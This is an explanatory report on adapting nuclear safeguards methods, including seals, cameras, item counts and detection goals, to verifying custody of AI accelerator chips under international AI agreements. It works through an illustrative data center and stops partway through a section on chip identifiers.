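# Seals, cameras and item counts from nuclear safeguards applied to the custody of AI chips

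## How nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras, and why this is proposed for AI chips

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to establish whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure what they find and compare the results with the state's declarations. They cannot stay at every site all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind and check them at the next visit.

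Since 2023, several AI governance researchers have proposed something similar for AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for large matrix calculations that companies use to train and run AI models. People can count chips, lock them in a room and check on them later, as they can with nuclear fuel rods, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Nobody is known to have built such a custody system for chips. Whether the nuclear techniques would work for chips depends on the details of those techniques and on how a running data center differs from a store of spent fuel.

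### Declare, verify, preserve

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, as the IAEA (2022) explains in its glossary of safeguards terms. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to its member states.

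At each site the operator, meaning the company or state body that runs it, keeps accounts of the material it holds, and the state reports them to the IAEA. The inspectorate (the general word for an outside body in the IAEA's position) then checks those accounts against the material itself. Between two stocktakings the bookkeeping comes down to one line:

$$\mathrm{MUF} = PB + X - Y - PE$$

Here $PB$ is the physical inventory at the beginning, $X$ is everything that came in, $Y$ is everything that went out, and $PE$ is the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero at plants that process powder, liquid or gas, because instruments have errors and material clings to pipes. The IAEA therefore evaluates the balance statistically at every such plant that holds or processes more than one "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material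 to make a first bomb.

When the material comes as whole items, such as fuel assemblies, counting them is enough to work out the equation. AI chips would be counted the same way. A site that began the year with 100,008 chips, received 300 and shipped 280 should hold 100,028, and a shortfall of one means either a missing chip or a clerical error.

Recounting and remeasuring everything at every visit would be slow, and for some material close to impossible, so inspectors use containment and surveillance to keep relying on an earlier count. Containment is physical structure, such as a wall, a cage or a welded vessel, that prevents anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance is the collection of information, by cameras, other instruments or inspectors, to detect undeclared movement or tampering. Together they give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing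 that a previously verified item is still the same item, in place and unaltered. A tamper-indicating seal closes the openings in the containment so that entry leaves damage an inspector can find later, though it does not keep anyone out.

A dry storage cask, for example, is a heavy steel or concrete vessel into which a power plant moves spent fuel after some years under water. While the fuel is still in the pond, inspectors can check the assemblies, for instance by the faint blue Cherenkov light that irradiated fuel gives off in water. An inspector watches the loading or a camera records it. Once the operator has closed the lid, an inspector fixes a seal across it and records the seal's identity, the cask's number and the contents. A year later, instead of opening the cask, an inspector checks that the original seal is in place and undamaged, and that no one has cut into the cask or swapped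 it for another. (The IAEA reports that its inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify dry storage casks in Canada in 2024.) If so, the measurement made in the pond is still valid, and inspectors can take inventory by counting casks.

That inference depends entirely on the first measurement. If the operator had loaded dummy assemblies and fooled the inspectors at the pond, the seal would have preserved a false entry. A seal on one cask also provides no information about fuel that the operator never declared. Containment and surveillance therefore support material accountancy but cannot replace it. They save the inspectorate a great deal of repeated work, and the IAEA describes continuity of knowledge through containment and sealing as "one of the most important elements" of its verification.

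### The nuclear system in numbers

The IAEA's summary of its work in 2023 gives exact figures, while the public figures for 2025 are rounded. They come from a video the agency showed at the opening of its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of sites comes from El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual safeguards statement.

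| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seals verified | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| In-field verifications | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | no count found |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | 1,367 | more than 1,400 |

The 2023 column works out at about four and a half field days per verification, and 19 seals and one camera per location. The numbers vary widely between locations, since a store full of casks can need many seals and a small laboratory hardly any. Nuclear inspectors worldwide use about as many cameras as a large airport might own.

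Some monitoring equipment sends its readings to the IAEA's offices, so inspectors do not always have to travel to collect the data. The agency monitored 165 facilities this way in 2023. Remote transmission matters most when inspectors cannot reach a site. The IAEA reports that investment in remote collection, unattended monitoring, and containment and surveillance played a vital role in keeping continuity of knowledge in Ukraine where the war impeded physical access. However, there were limits to what the agency could verify. According to a statement by the EU (2026) to the IAEA's board, the agency reached a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, but not the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some of the declared material.

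Iran is the harder case. In June 2026, after a year in which US and Israeli attacks had hit its nuclear sites, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The agency estimated that Iran's stock before the conflict included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, but Iran had not told it how much survived or where it was. In February, Iran had called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the circumstances (IAEA, 2026). According to the EU statement, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

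Those seals may all be intact, but inspectors learn nothing from them without access, and the same would be true of seals on chips. A state that wants to end the arrangement can refuse access, and the equipment can then provide at most an accurate record up to that day. This may still be worth having in an agreement on AI, because a refusal is public and other governments can respond to it, though it is weaker than keeping the chips where they are.

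### What stands in an AI rack

A modern AI data center consists of rows of racks, steel frames about the height of a wardrobe. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack announced in 2024, is a useful example for custody. According to Nvidia's specification, it holds 72 Blackwell accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors. They sit in 18 compute trays, flat metal drawers that slide in from the front, each with four accelerators and two general-purpose processors. The tray is usually the smallest part that a technician swaps on the data center floor. For counting purposes, an accelerator is the finished package that the maker sells, even though each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon.

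The accelerators in a rack work as one machine, so they need very fast links to each other. Nine more trays hold the switches for these links, and thousands of copper cables at the back connect the switches to the compute trays. Other cables, mostly optical, connect the rack to the rest of the cluster. Power shelves convert the building's supply to direct current and feed it to a busbar, a thick copper conductor that runs up the back of the rack. Every tray plugs into this busbar. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Air cannot carry that much heat away from so small a space, so liquid flows through cold plates on the chips, and each tray has couplings that let a technician disconnect it without draining the rest.

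This design is mostly inconvenient for inspectors. A cask has one lid, while a rack has 27 trays that come out from the front, cables that run to other racks, and pipes that need attention when they leak. If the rack has outer doors, they were designed for airflow and tidiness rather than containment.

As a worked example, suppose an operator runs 1,389 such racks at an imaginary site. The site would hold 100,008 accelerators in 25,002 compute trays, and the racks alone would draw around 167 megawatts.

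Sealing every compute tray in the 1,389 racks would take 25,002 seals, about as many as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Sealing the front and back of each rack would take 2,778, more than a tenth of that number. One camera per rack would require about as many cameras as the agency has in total. These numbers don't rule the idea out, because 1,389 racks in a few halls are far easier to walk past than 1,400 sites around the world, and one camera can cover many racks. But copying the nuclear pattern item by item, with a seal on every object of value, would be a poor starting point.

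### Where the proposal comes from

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is an early and careful statement of the analogy. Baker started from the objection that governments might agree on rules for AI but have no way to check that others were following them. He reviewed how three kinds of nuclear agreement were verified and asked how AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips would compare. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, the problems he foresaw would be about as hard as those that nuclear arms control had managed. Inspectors would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments would need to set up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there was the political will to do so. Baker also described ways a state might divert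 chips, which help determine what a custody system would have to detect.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centers. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, need no permission from the suspected state. Others do, including data center inspections and mechanisms in the chips that report their location or use. Seals and cameras fall under inspections. The comparison shows that much of the problem lies outside any custody system, because a seal in a declared data center can't reveal an undeclared one.

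The most detailed legal text comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs. Members would bring their larger groups of chips, called "covered chip clusters", into declared facilities under monitoring. A covered chip cluster is any set of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic commonly used in training, so two of the 25,002 trays at the illustrative site would exceed that threshold.

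The draft treaty allows several means of monitoring, including resident inspectors, "tamper-proof" cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. "Tamper-indicating" would be a safer requirement than "tamper-proof", because nuclear inspectors generally assume that a determined state with the equipment in its own building can defeat any single device given time. They therefore ask for devices on which an attack is hard to hide.

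The draft goes well beyond custody, since it also aims to establish what the chips are computing. Seals, cameras and counts help inspectors check only that the declared chips are still there and have not been swapped for others. That is nearly enough for chips that an agreement requires to be switched off and stored, because chips in a sealed, unpowered room cannot train AI models. Chips that stay in use also need their workloads monitored, and any scheme for doing so depends on some form of custody. An inspectorate that monitors the workloads of 100,008 chips learns little if the operator can remove 5,000 of them unnoticed. This dependence seems to be the best argument for working out the physical checks in detail, whatever one thinks of the treaty that MIRI wants.

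### What governments have accepted

As of December 2026, no government is known to have let outside inspectors seal its AI chips, watch them by camera or count them, and no international body has a mandate to do so. The MIRI text is a draft by researchers, and no state backs it.

Governments regulate chips as physical goods mainly through export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and its officials can visit foreign buyers to check that a shipment is where the licence requires it to be. Such a visit resembles a nuclear inspection in that someone looks for a declared item at a declared place. However, the officials leave nothing behind, such as a seal or camera, that would show whether the chips were later moved. The exporting country also accepts no checks on its own chips.

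Nuclear safeguards are a limited precedent for AI chips because only states without nuclear weapons must accept them on all their nuclear material. In the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), the IAEA works under voluntary offers, and El Balad reports that its conclusions there cover material in selected facilities. An agreement on AI chips would be of little use on those terms, because the countries it would most need to bind are the United States and China. It would have to require from the start a degree of access that neither has granted for its nuclear material as a whole.

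### How chips differ from nuclear material

Inspectors constantly rely on the fact that uranium and plutonium are radioactive. An inspector who doubts what is in a container can often check it with a radiation detector. In 2023 the IAEA used 1,056 systems for non-destructive assay, which measure material without taking a piece of it, many of them by its radiation. The agency also collected 600 environmental samples that year, including dust, and traces in such samples can point to nuclear work that a state never declared.

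Unlike nuclear material, an AI chip emits no radiation that inspectors could use to identify it. A dummy with the right casing and label looks the same from outside, and a chip leaves no residue in a room where it was once kept. A running chip draws power and gives off heat, which is some help, but a chip stored in a crate does neither. Inspectors would have to identify chips by their markings, electronic responses or performance on a test, all of which require closer contact with the operator's equipment than a radiation detector does.

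A second difference is how often people need access. An operator may leave a storage cask shut for decades, while technicians frequently open racks to replace failed trays, reseat cables and stop leaks, at rates that vary with the hardware and its age. Each opening ends the continuity that a seal on that rack had provided. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes monitor an area instead of sealing each object in it. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains, which detect intrusion into a defined zone, at five facilities in four states as an alternative to sealing casks individually. This approach would transfer fairly well to a data hall if few people needed to enter.

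The other nuclear method, monitoring material with unattended instruments, transfers badly to chips. A plant in Japan, whose main building is due to be complete by March 2028, will make fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. The material will be moving through the process, so no seal could stay on it. The IAEA's draft approach there relies heavily on unattended instruments that measure and monitor the material and send data out. Those instruments work because they can detect the material's radiation. Chips are also in frequent use, but they don't emit radiation that would let inspectors follow them without touching them. Power and network readings might fill part of the gap while a chip is running, but nothing comparable covers the trip from the rack to the repair bench.

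AI chips also lose their value much faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a stolen kilogram would still be usable in a bomb many decades later. Accelerators lose most of their value within years as better ones appear, and large companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A diverter who hoards old chips therefore holds a shrinking asset, although a large enough pile of them can still train a model. Fast depreciation also means that chips are replaced often. If the illustrative site replaced a fifth of its accelerators each year, some 20,000 chips would leave and another 20,000 would arrive, or more than five full racks a week in each direction, on top of repairs. Because spent fuel mostly stays in place and chips do not, much of the work in a chip custody system would be tracking arrivals and departures.

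One advantage of the fast turnover of AI hardware is that new features for inspectors could spread quickly. The IAEA now works with the designers of new reactors and repositories on "safeguards by design", which means deciding where the seals, cameras and sensors will go while the design can still change. Nuclear plants last for half a century, so the benefit arrives slowly. AI racks, by contrast, have a new generation every year or two. If governments ever agreed to custody, manufacturers could add doors that accept a seal, or trays with identities that an inspector can read from the aisle, and most of the chips in service would have these features within about five years.

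## Deciding what loss must be detected, and how soon

To choose seals, place cameras and plan visits, an engineer needs to know how many missing chips the system must detect, how soon, and how often the check may fail. The broad aim of keeping AI chips in permitted use does not specify these numbers. Nuclear inspectors started from an equally broad aim, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and the IAEA turned it into numbers like these.

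### From a political aim to a detection goal

The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each nuclear material, which is the rough amount needed for a first bomb. The figure allows for losses in converting and machining the material, so it differs from a critical mass. How soon inspectors need to detect a loss depends on how much work the diverter still has to do to turn the material into a bomb. They have less time for plutonium metal, which is nearly ready for use, than for plutonium in spent fuel, which must first go through a chemical plant.

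| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to convert it into metal bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and other compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Same as plutonium |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
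| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months |

These times are deliberately pessimistic. The agency assumes that the state has already built the plants, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and finished the other parts of the weapon, and it leaves out the time needed for transport and final assembly. Its usual timeliness goals follow the same order: one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel, and one year for the remaining materials.

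The last number is the detection probability, the chance that a check finds at least one defect if a significant quantity is missing. It need not be close to 100%. For fresh reactor fuel, for example, inspectors might count every item, then measure enough of them for a 50% chance of finding a gross defect, such as a dummy. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the agency accepts lower probabilities and longer delays where it has concluded that a state has no secret nuclear facilities, because the state would have nowhere to process diverted material in secret.

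The IAEA also plans for both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the accounting period.

### Chips have no agreed equivalent

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only some specify a computing threshold. Researchers who quantify a serious violation give widely different numbers. For a rough estimate of inspection costs, Baker assumed that a violator would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers uses of thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,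 2025), sets its threshold at the capacity of 16 H100s and describes its figures as best guesses. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya asks readers what scale of covert evasion would be consequential.

An appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists what the choice depends on, including which AI activities need monitoring, whether a cheater can train a model on scattered chips, and what the monitoring costs. The biggest disagreement seems to be over which training runs are dangerous. Once an agreement sets a limit on training, the number of chips is a matter of arithmetic:

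$$N = \frac{C}{R \times u \times t}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run and $R$ is the number that one chip can perform per second. Utilization, $u$, is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and $t$ is the time available in seconds.

As an illustration, take the limit of $10^{24}$ operations above which the draft treaty would ban a training run, and the Blackwell chips at the illustrative site. Scher and colleagues put the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A Blackwell chip manages about two and a half times as many, or $2.5 \times 10^{15}$. They regard 50% utilization as realistic but optimistic. Give the cheater 90 days, since the draft would have each state update its register of chips at least that often:

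$$N = \frac{10^{24}}{2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times 7{,}776{,}000} \approx 103$$

Those 103 chips would fill a rack and a half, about a thousandth of the site. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. Its last two columns use $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold for California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

| Time available | H100s for $10^{24}$ | Blackwells for $10^{24}$ | H100s for $10^{26}$ | Blackwells for $10^{26}$ |
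|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 781 | 309 | 78,000 | 30,900 |
| 90 days | 261 | 103 | 26,000 | 10,300 |
| 365 days | 65 | 26 | 6,400 | 2,500 |

A cheater who can wait a year needs about a quarter as many chips as one who has 90 days. Moving from the H100 to Blackwell cuts the number by 60%, and a chip twice as fast as Blackwell would halve it again. Using an 8-bit number format would also halve the number, because the H100 and Blackwell both run about twice as fast in that format. On the same assumptions, 10,000 to 100,000 H100s running for a year would complete between $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations. The violation Baker had in mind is therefore at least a hundred times larger than the smallest run the draft treaty would ban.

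Scher and colleagues derived the draft's cluster limit from the same formula by fixing the number of chips at 16 H100s and solving for time. Using the 8-bit format, that cluster would need 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations, where the draft would start to require approval and monitoring, and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Seven Blackwell chips exceed the limit. An operator who moved two trays, eight chips in total, to an undeclared basement would break the rule at once but would need about 19 months to finish a banned run.

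An inspectorate can set its goal quantity above the legal limit. Nuclear inspectors plan around 8 kg of plutonium, though a state may not divert even 1 kg. At the illustrative site, a 90% chance of detecting the loss of seven chips would require checking about 28,000 chips picked at random, while about 2,200 would be enough for the loss of 103. With the larger goal quantity, smaller thefts are more likely to succeed, and they can add up. A state with ten such sites could take 11 chips from each, or 110 in total, so the goal has to cover the state's chips as a whole.

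### Trading time against quantity

Chips have no fixed conversion time, because a cheater with more of them can finish a given run sooner. A thousand Blackwell chips would complete the $10^{24}$ run in about nine days. The sensible goal quantity therefore depends on how often inspectors visit.

Suppose inspectors account for every chip every 90 days and the operator removes some just after they leave. The operator would need at least 103 chips to finish the run before the next count. Monthly counts would raise that minimum to 309, and yearly counts would lower it to 26. Frequent counts lead to earlier discovery and force the operator to take more chips, which is harder to hide.

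This reasoning assumes that a count will reveal any missing chips. If the operator can falsify the records for each removal, they may be safer diverting chips gradually. An operator who took one chip a week and used each immediately would complete the same run in about a year, with 52 chips. If the site replaces a fifth of its accelerators each year, nearly 400 leave in an ordinary week, and one more would be easy to misrecord.

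Unlike a goal quantity for plutonium, one for chips would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the limit on training fell at the same rate, the figure of 103 chips would fall to four after three years, even if hardware got no faster.

Small diversions are also hard to find once the chips have left the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 120 kilowatts per rack, 103 Blackwell chips would draw only about 170 kilowatts. Detecting diversions of this size therefore has to depend mainly on checks at the declared site.

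A reasonable starting goal for the illustrative site would be a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 103 chips within 90 days. This goal assumes that the $10^{24}$ limit is right. An agreement with a limit of $10^{26}$ operations could allow losses a hundred times larger and would need far fewer inspections.

### How chips could go missing

Baker went through the ways a state could obtain or hide chips, from secret production to faked destruction, and matched a check to each. The table covers the routes that pass through a declared data center. Its substitution entry comes from the IAEA's list of concealment methods, which includes replacing diverted fuel with dummy assemblies.

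| Route | What the operator does | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes a listed chip away and leaves the record unchanged | Inspectors choose identifiers at random from the item list and ask to see those chips; seals and cameras cover the ways out |
| Substitution | Leaves a dummy, or an older chip with a false label | Electronic identity checks and performance tests; seals on equipment that has already passed |
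| Tampering | Leaves the chip in place but alters its identifier or a required security feature | Close examination of a random sample; cameras where people handle chips |
| Undeclared addition | Installs unlisted chips among the listed ones or in a hidden room | A full count of the room; comparison of the building with its plans; inspectors at the exits during the count |
| Loss in transit or at disposal | Reports a chip as shipped or destroyed and keeps it | Checks at both ends of the journey; cameras and location trackers on vehicles; inspectors present at the destruction |

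A plain count detects removals but misses substitutions, because a dummy can fill a chip's slot. An operator can also hide removals from a spot check by claiming that the requested chips left the day before. Baker proposes a minimum holding period between a chip's arrival and its departure, so that inspectors always have enough chips to request. An operator might also borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit. Matching identifiers would expose crude attempts, and same-day counts at several sites would make careful ones harder.

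An operator could cheat by smuggling unlisted chips into a monitored site, which already has power, cooling and fast networks. The chips could do undeclared work there and later stand in for listed chips that the operator wanted to remove.

Chips are probably most vulnerable to diversion when they leave the building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that diversion during transport becomes easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, and a single truck could carry the 26 trays that hold 103 chips. Chips could also be diverted at disposal, because a chip reported as scrap may still work. The draft treaty would count broken and surplus chips as functional until its technical body had certified their destruction. Baker suggests that retired chips could instead be stored until they are obsolete. Storage would be cheap, but it works only if obsolete chips are useless for training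 even in large numbers.

### Whether several layers make the whole reliable

Baker tentatively judges such a system highly reliable because a cheater would face at least five layers of defense against using many chips at undeclared locations, and three against tampering with chips at declared ones. The five consist of at least two checks on chips leaving declared control, at least two searches for them in their new location, and human sources such as informants. If each layer works independently, the chance that at least one of them catches the cheater is

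$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

where $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the detection probabilities of the separate layers. Five layers that each catch half of all attempts would together catch 97%, and three would catch 88%.

But real layers share weaknesses. Spot checks and camera reviews both depend on an accurate item list and on inspectors getting access, and one bribed inspector could undermine both. If there is a 20% chance that the cheater has a trick or an accomplice that defeats every layer at once, the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 80%, no matter how many layers the designers add.

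The number of useful layers also depends on how many chips are missing. Satellite images and records of equipment purchases may well reveal a secret data center with 10,000 chips, the low end of Baker's assumption, but they are much less likely to reveal one with 103. Someone diverting that few chips mainly has to beat about three of the five layers: the spot checks, the cameras and the informants.

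The nuclear record offers some support. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred states, but they have also never had to catch such an attempt. Iraq planned one and dropped it after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. But inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities under the older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared ones.

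In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed a different set of six "largely independent" layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat cameras at data centers and inspections for undeclared clusters as less robust supplements. They expect that states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until research and development has made substantial progress. Their aim is broader than custody, since they also want to verify what the chips compute. Even so, their assessment is a reason to test each custody measure against people trying to defeat it before relying on the number of layers.

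### The covert adversary

How much detection is enough depends on the cheater. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together with the best cyberattack capabilities in the world. Even that state would usually want to remain in the agreement while breaking it. Cankaya borrows a model of this behaviour from the computer scientists Aumann and Lindell: a covert adversary cheats only when it is unlikely enough to be caught. Detection deters it if

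$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $L$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain from cheating. If being caught would cost four times as much as cheating would gain, any detection probability above 25% is enough.

Nobody can measure $L$ or $G$ for a government, and the IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify. A state that expected advanced AI to give it a lasting military advantage might put $G$ so high that even a 90% chance of detection would not deter it. The inequality is still useful because it separates $p$, which an inspectorate can raise through its own work, from $L$, which depends on what other governments would do with the evidence.

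A covert adversary is more likely to be caught the more often it removes chips. Suppose an operator removes one chip a week, and each removal has an independent 5% chance of detection. The chance of getting through the year unnoticed is then $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. But the removals may not be independent. Cankaya notes that an attacker can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until it has a reliable method. After that, making 52 removals may be hardly riskier than making one.

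The cheater can also claim that the loss was a mistake. If three chips are missing, inspectors cannot tell from the count alone whether a technician mistyped a serial number or the government took them. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but that treating every fault as a deliberate violation would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate anomalies.

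### When the state stops hiding

This model does not cover a state that no longer cares about being caught. The state's police could escort the inspectors out, cut the seals and keep every chip. The custody system would detect the violation, probably within hours, but would fail to keep the chips under control. Scher and colleagues accept that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, other action to disrupt the AI project.

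The value of such a warning depends on how quickly the state can use what it has seized. The illustrative site's 100,008 chips are already installed and connected. If the software and data were ready and utilization stayed at 50%, the chips could finish a run of $10^{24}$ operations in a little over two hours, before any government could respond. A run of $10^{26}$ would take about nine days, similar to the 7–10 days that the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb components. A run of $10^{27}$ would take three months, which leaves time to impose sanctions or cut off supplies.

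Even agreements that end this way can delay a state's progress. The special nuclear agreements with North Korea and Iran that Baker reviewed all collapsed, often openly, but two of them held for years and probably slowed the weapons programs. For AI chips, the way to get a longer warning is to limit how many working chips a state could seize. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the existing chips and their supply chain were decommissioned. They chose instead to let the chips remain in use, accepting a shorter warning to keep the benefits of today's AI.

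## Taking the first inventory: identifying and counting the chips

Inspectors need a reliable record of the original 100,008 chips before they can detect the loss of 103. Seals and cameras only preserve that record, so if the operator gets 200 dummies past the first count, inspectors will spend the following years guarding them as if they were real chips.

The IAEA faces the same problem when a safeguards agreement takes effect. The state sends an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to check it. After that, the IAEA verifies the inventory each time the operator takes stock. The proposed procedure below adapts these inventories to chips.

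### The inventory step by step

The operator stops moving chips until the count is over. Baker gathers from IAEA publications that nuclear plants tend to shut down for this. An AI site could probably keep computing, because a chip stays in its slot while it runs. Only repairs, deliveries and shipments would have to wait, so a failed tray would stay in place for a few days. Inspectors count one hall at a time and close each hall when they finish, so nobody can carry chips from a counted hall into an uncounted one. The IAEA uses seals and cameras during inventories for the same reason, and also to isolate material that inspectors haven't measured yet.

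The operator gives the inspectors a list of the chips, showing each one's identifier, tray, position in a rack and status, such as running, spare or awaiting repair. The operator must hand it over before learning which chips the inspectors will ask to see. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators send such data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check the plant against what the operator has already declared. IAEA rules also require every correction to identify the entry it corrects, which makes it harder to change the list without the inspectors noticing.

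Before they enter a hall, inspectors can search the list for duplicate identifiers and compare it with the manufacturer's sales records. If the manufacturer delivered 105,000 chips and the list contains 100,008, the operator must explain the other 4,992. Counting the chips at the site would not reveal this gap, because those 4,992 may never have arrived there.

Inspectors count every rack and tray, including spares in storage, and check rooms that supposedly hold no chips. The totals should be 1,389 racks and 25,002 compute trays. An inspector in the aisle can see the trays but not the four accelerators inside each one, so the chip count depends partly on what the operator reports.

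The IAEA sorts items into groups with similar properties, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Running chips and crated spares would belong in different strata, since inspectors cannot query a crated chip electronically. The inspectors draw the random numbers themselves, after the freeze. If they used the simpler method of checking every fifth item, an operator who guessed the pattern could put dummies in the positions they skipped.

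Inspectors should sample from both the list and the hardware on the floor. To find missing chips, they pick entries from the list and ask to see the hardware. This test would not catch an operator who hides 500 extra chips among the declared ones, so inspectors also pick hardware on the floor and look for it in the list.

A technician gives the inspectors access to each selected chip, and they check whether it is the one on the list. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on AI training. Under this proposal, the inspector first matches the chip's serial number to the one requested, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads a log of the chip's activity and examines the chip for tampering. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected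 servers to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives.

To reconcile the inventory, inspectors compare their findings with the list. For whole items, the difference should be zero. One missing chip in a random sample suggests that more are missing across the site. If inspectors check 300 chips and one is missing, the best single estimate for the whole site is about 333 missing. But honest mistakes will also turn up. If one entry in a thousand contains a typing error, a sample of 3,000 will include about three. The IAEA's methods include a follow-up plan, with an additional sample, for when the first sample turns up defects.

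The reconciled list becomes the opening inventory for the next period. Later inventories can take less work where seals are still intact. For example, if a reactor runs all year, the IAEA can accept the operator's list for a core that has stayed under seal since the previous inventory, and verify the fuel when the core is next opened. The first inventory will probably take the most work because inspectors have no earlier seals to rely on.

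### Present, genuine and working

A full slot may not hold the listed chip, and the listed chip may not work. Nuclear inspectors use checks of increasing precision. Counting finds missing items, which the IAEA calls gross defects, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Weighing and radiation measurements, with uncertainties of roughly 1–10%, can find items from which someone has taken part of the material (partial defects). To find smaller losses (bias defects), the agency sends samples to a laboratory that can measure to within about 0.1–1%.

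For chips, an empty slot or a dummy would be a gross defect. A tray with three real accelerators and one dummy would be a partial defect if inspectors treat the tray as the item. Bias defects have no obvious counterpart, since nobody can remove 1% of a chip and use that piece to train a model.

Burnt-out chips from the repair bench would make convincing dummies because they have the right weight, casing and markings, and some may still report the right serial number. Inspectors have to see each chip working to rule them out.

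One possible test is to give the chip two large matrices of random numbers, time how long it takes to multiply them and check the answer. To check it, the inspector multiplies the chip's answer by a random column of numbers, then multiplies the second matrix by that same column and the first matrix by the result. If the chip computed correctly, the two final columns agree apart from rounding errors. This check takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, so the inspector can use a laptop to test a much faster machine.

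A dummy with a network connection could forward the problem to a real accelerator elsewhere and return the answer. The operator would therefore have to disconnect the rack from the rest of the cluster during the test. All 72 chips should also run the test at the same time, because otherwise a few real chips could run it in turn on behalf of dummies in the same rack. The test interrupts paying work, which is a reason to reserve it for a sample.

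### Four kinds of identifier

**Printed serial numbers** are the simplest identifier, and inspectors can read them without trusting any electronics. But in a liquid-cooled tray, a metal cold plate covers each accelerator. To see a marking on the chip, an inspector needs a technician to pull out the tray, open it and perhaps remove the plate. The label on the front of the tray is easier to read but identifies only the tray.

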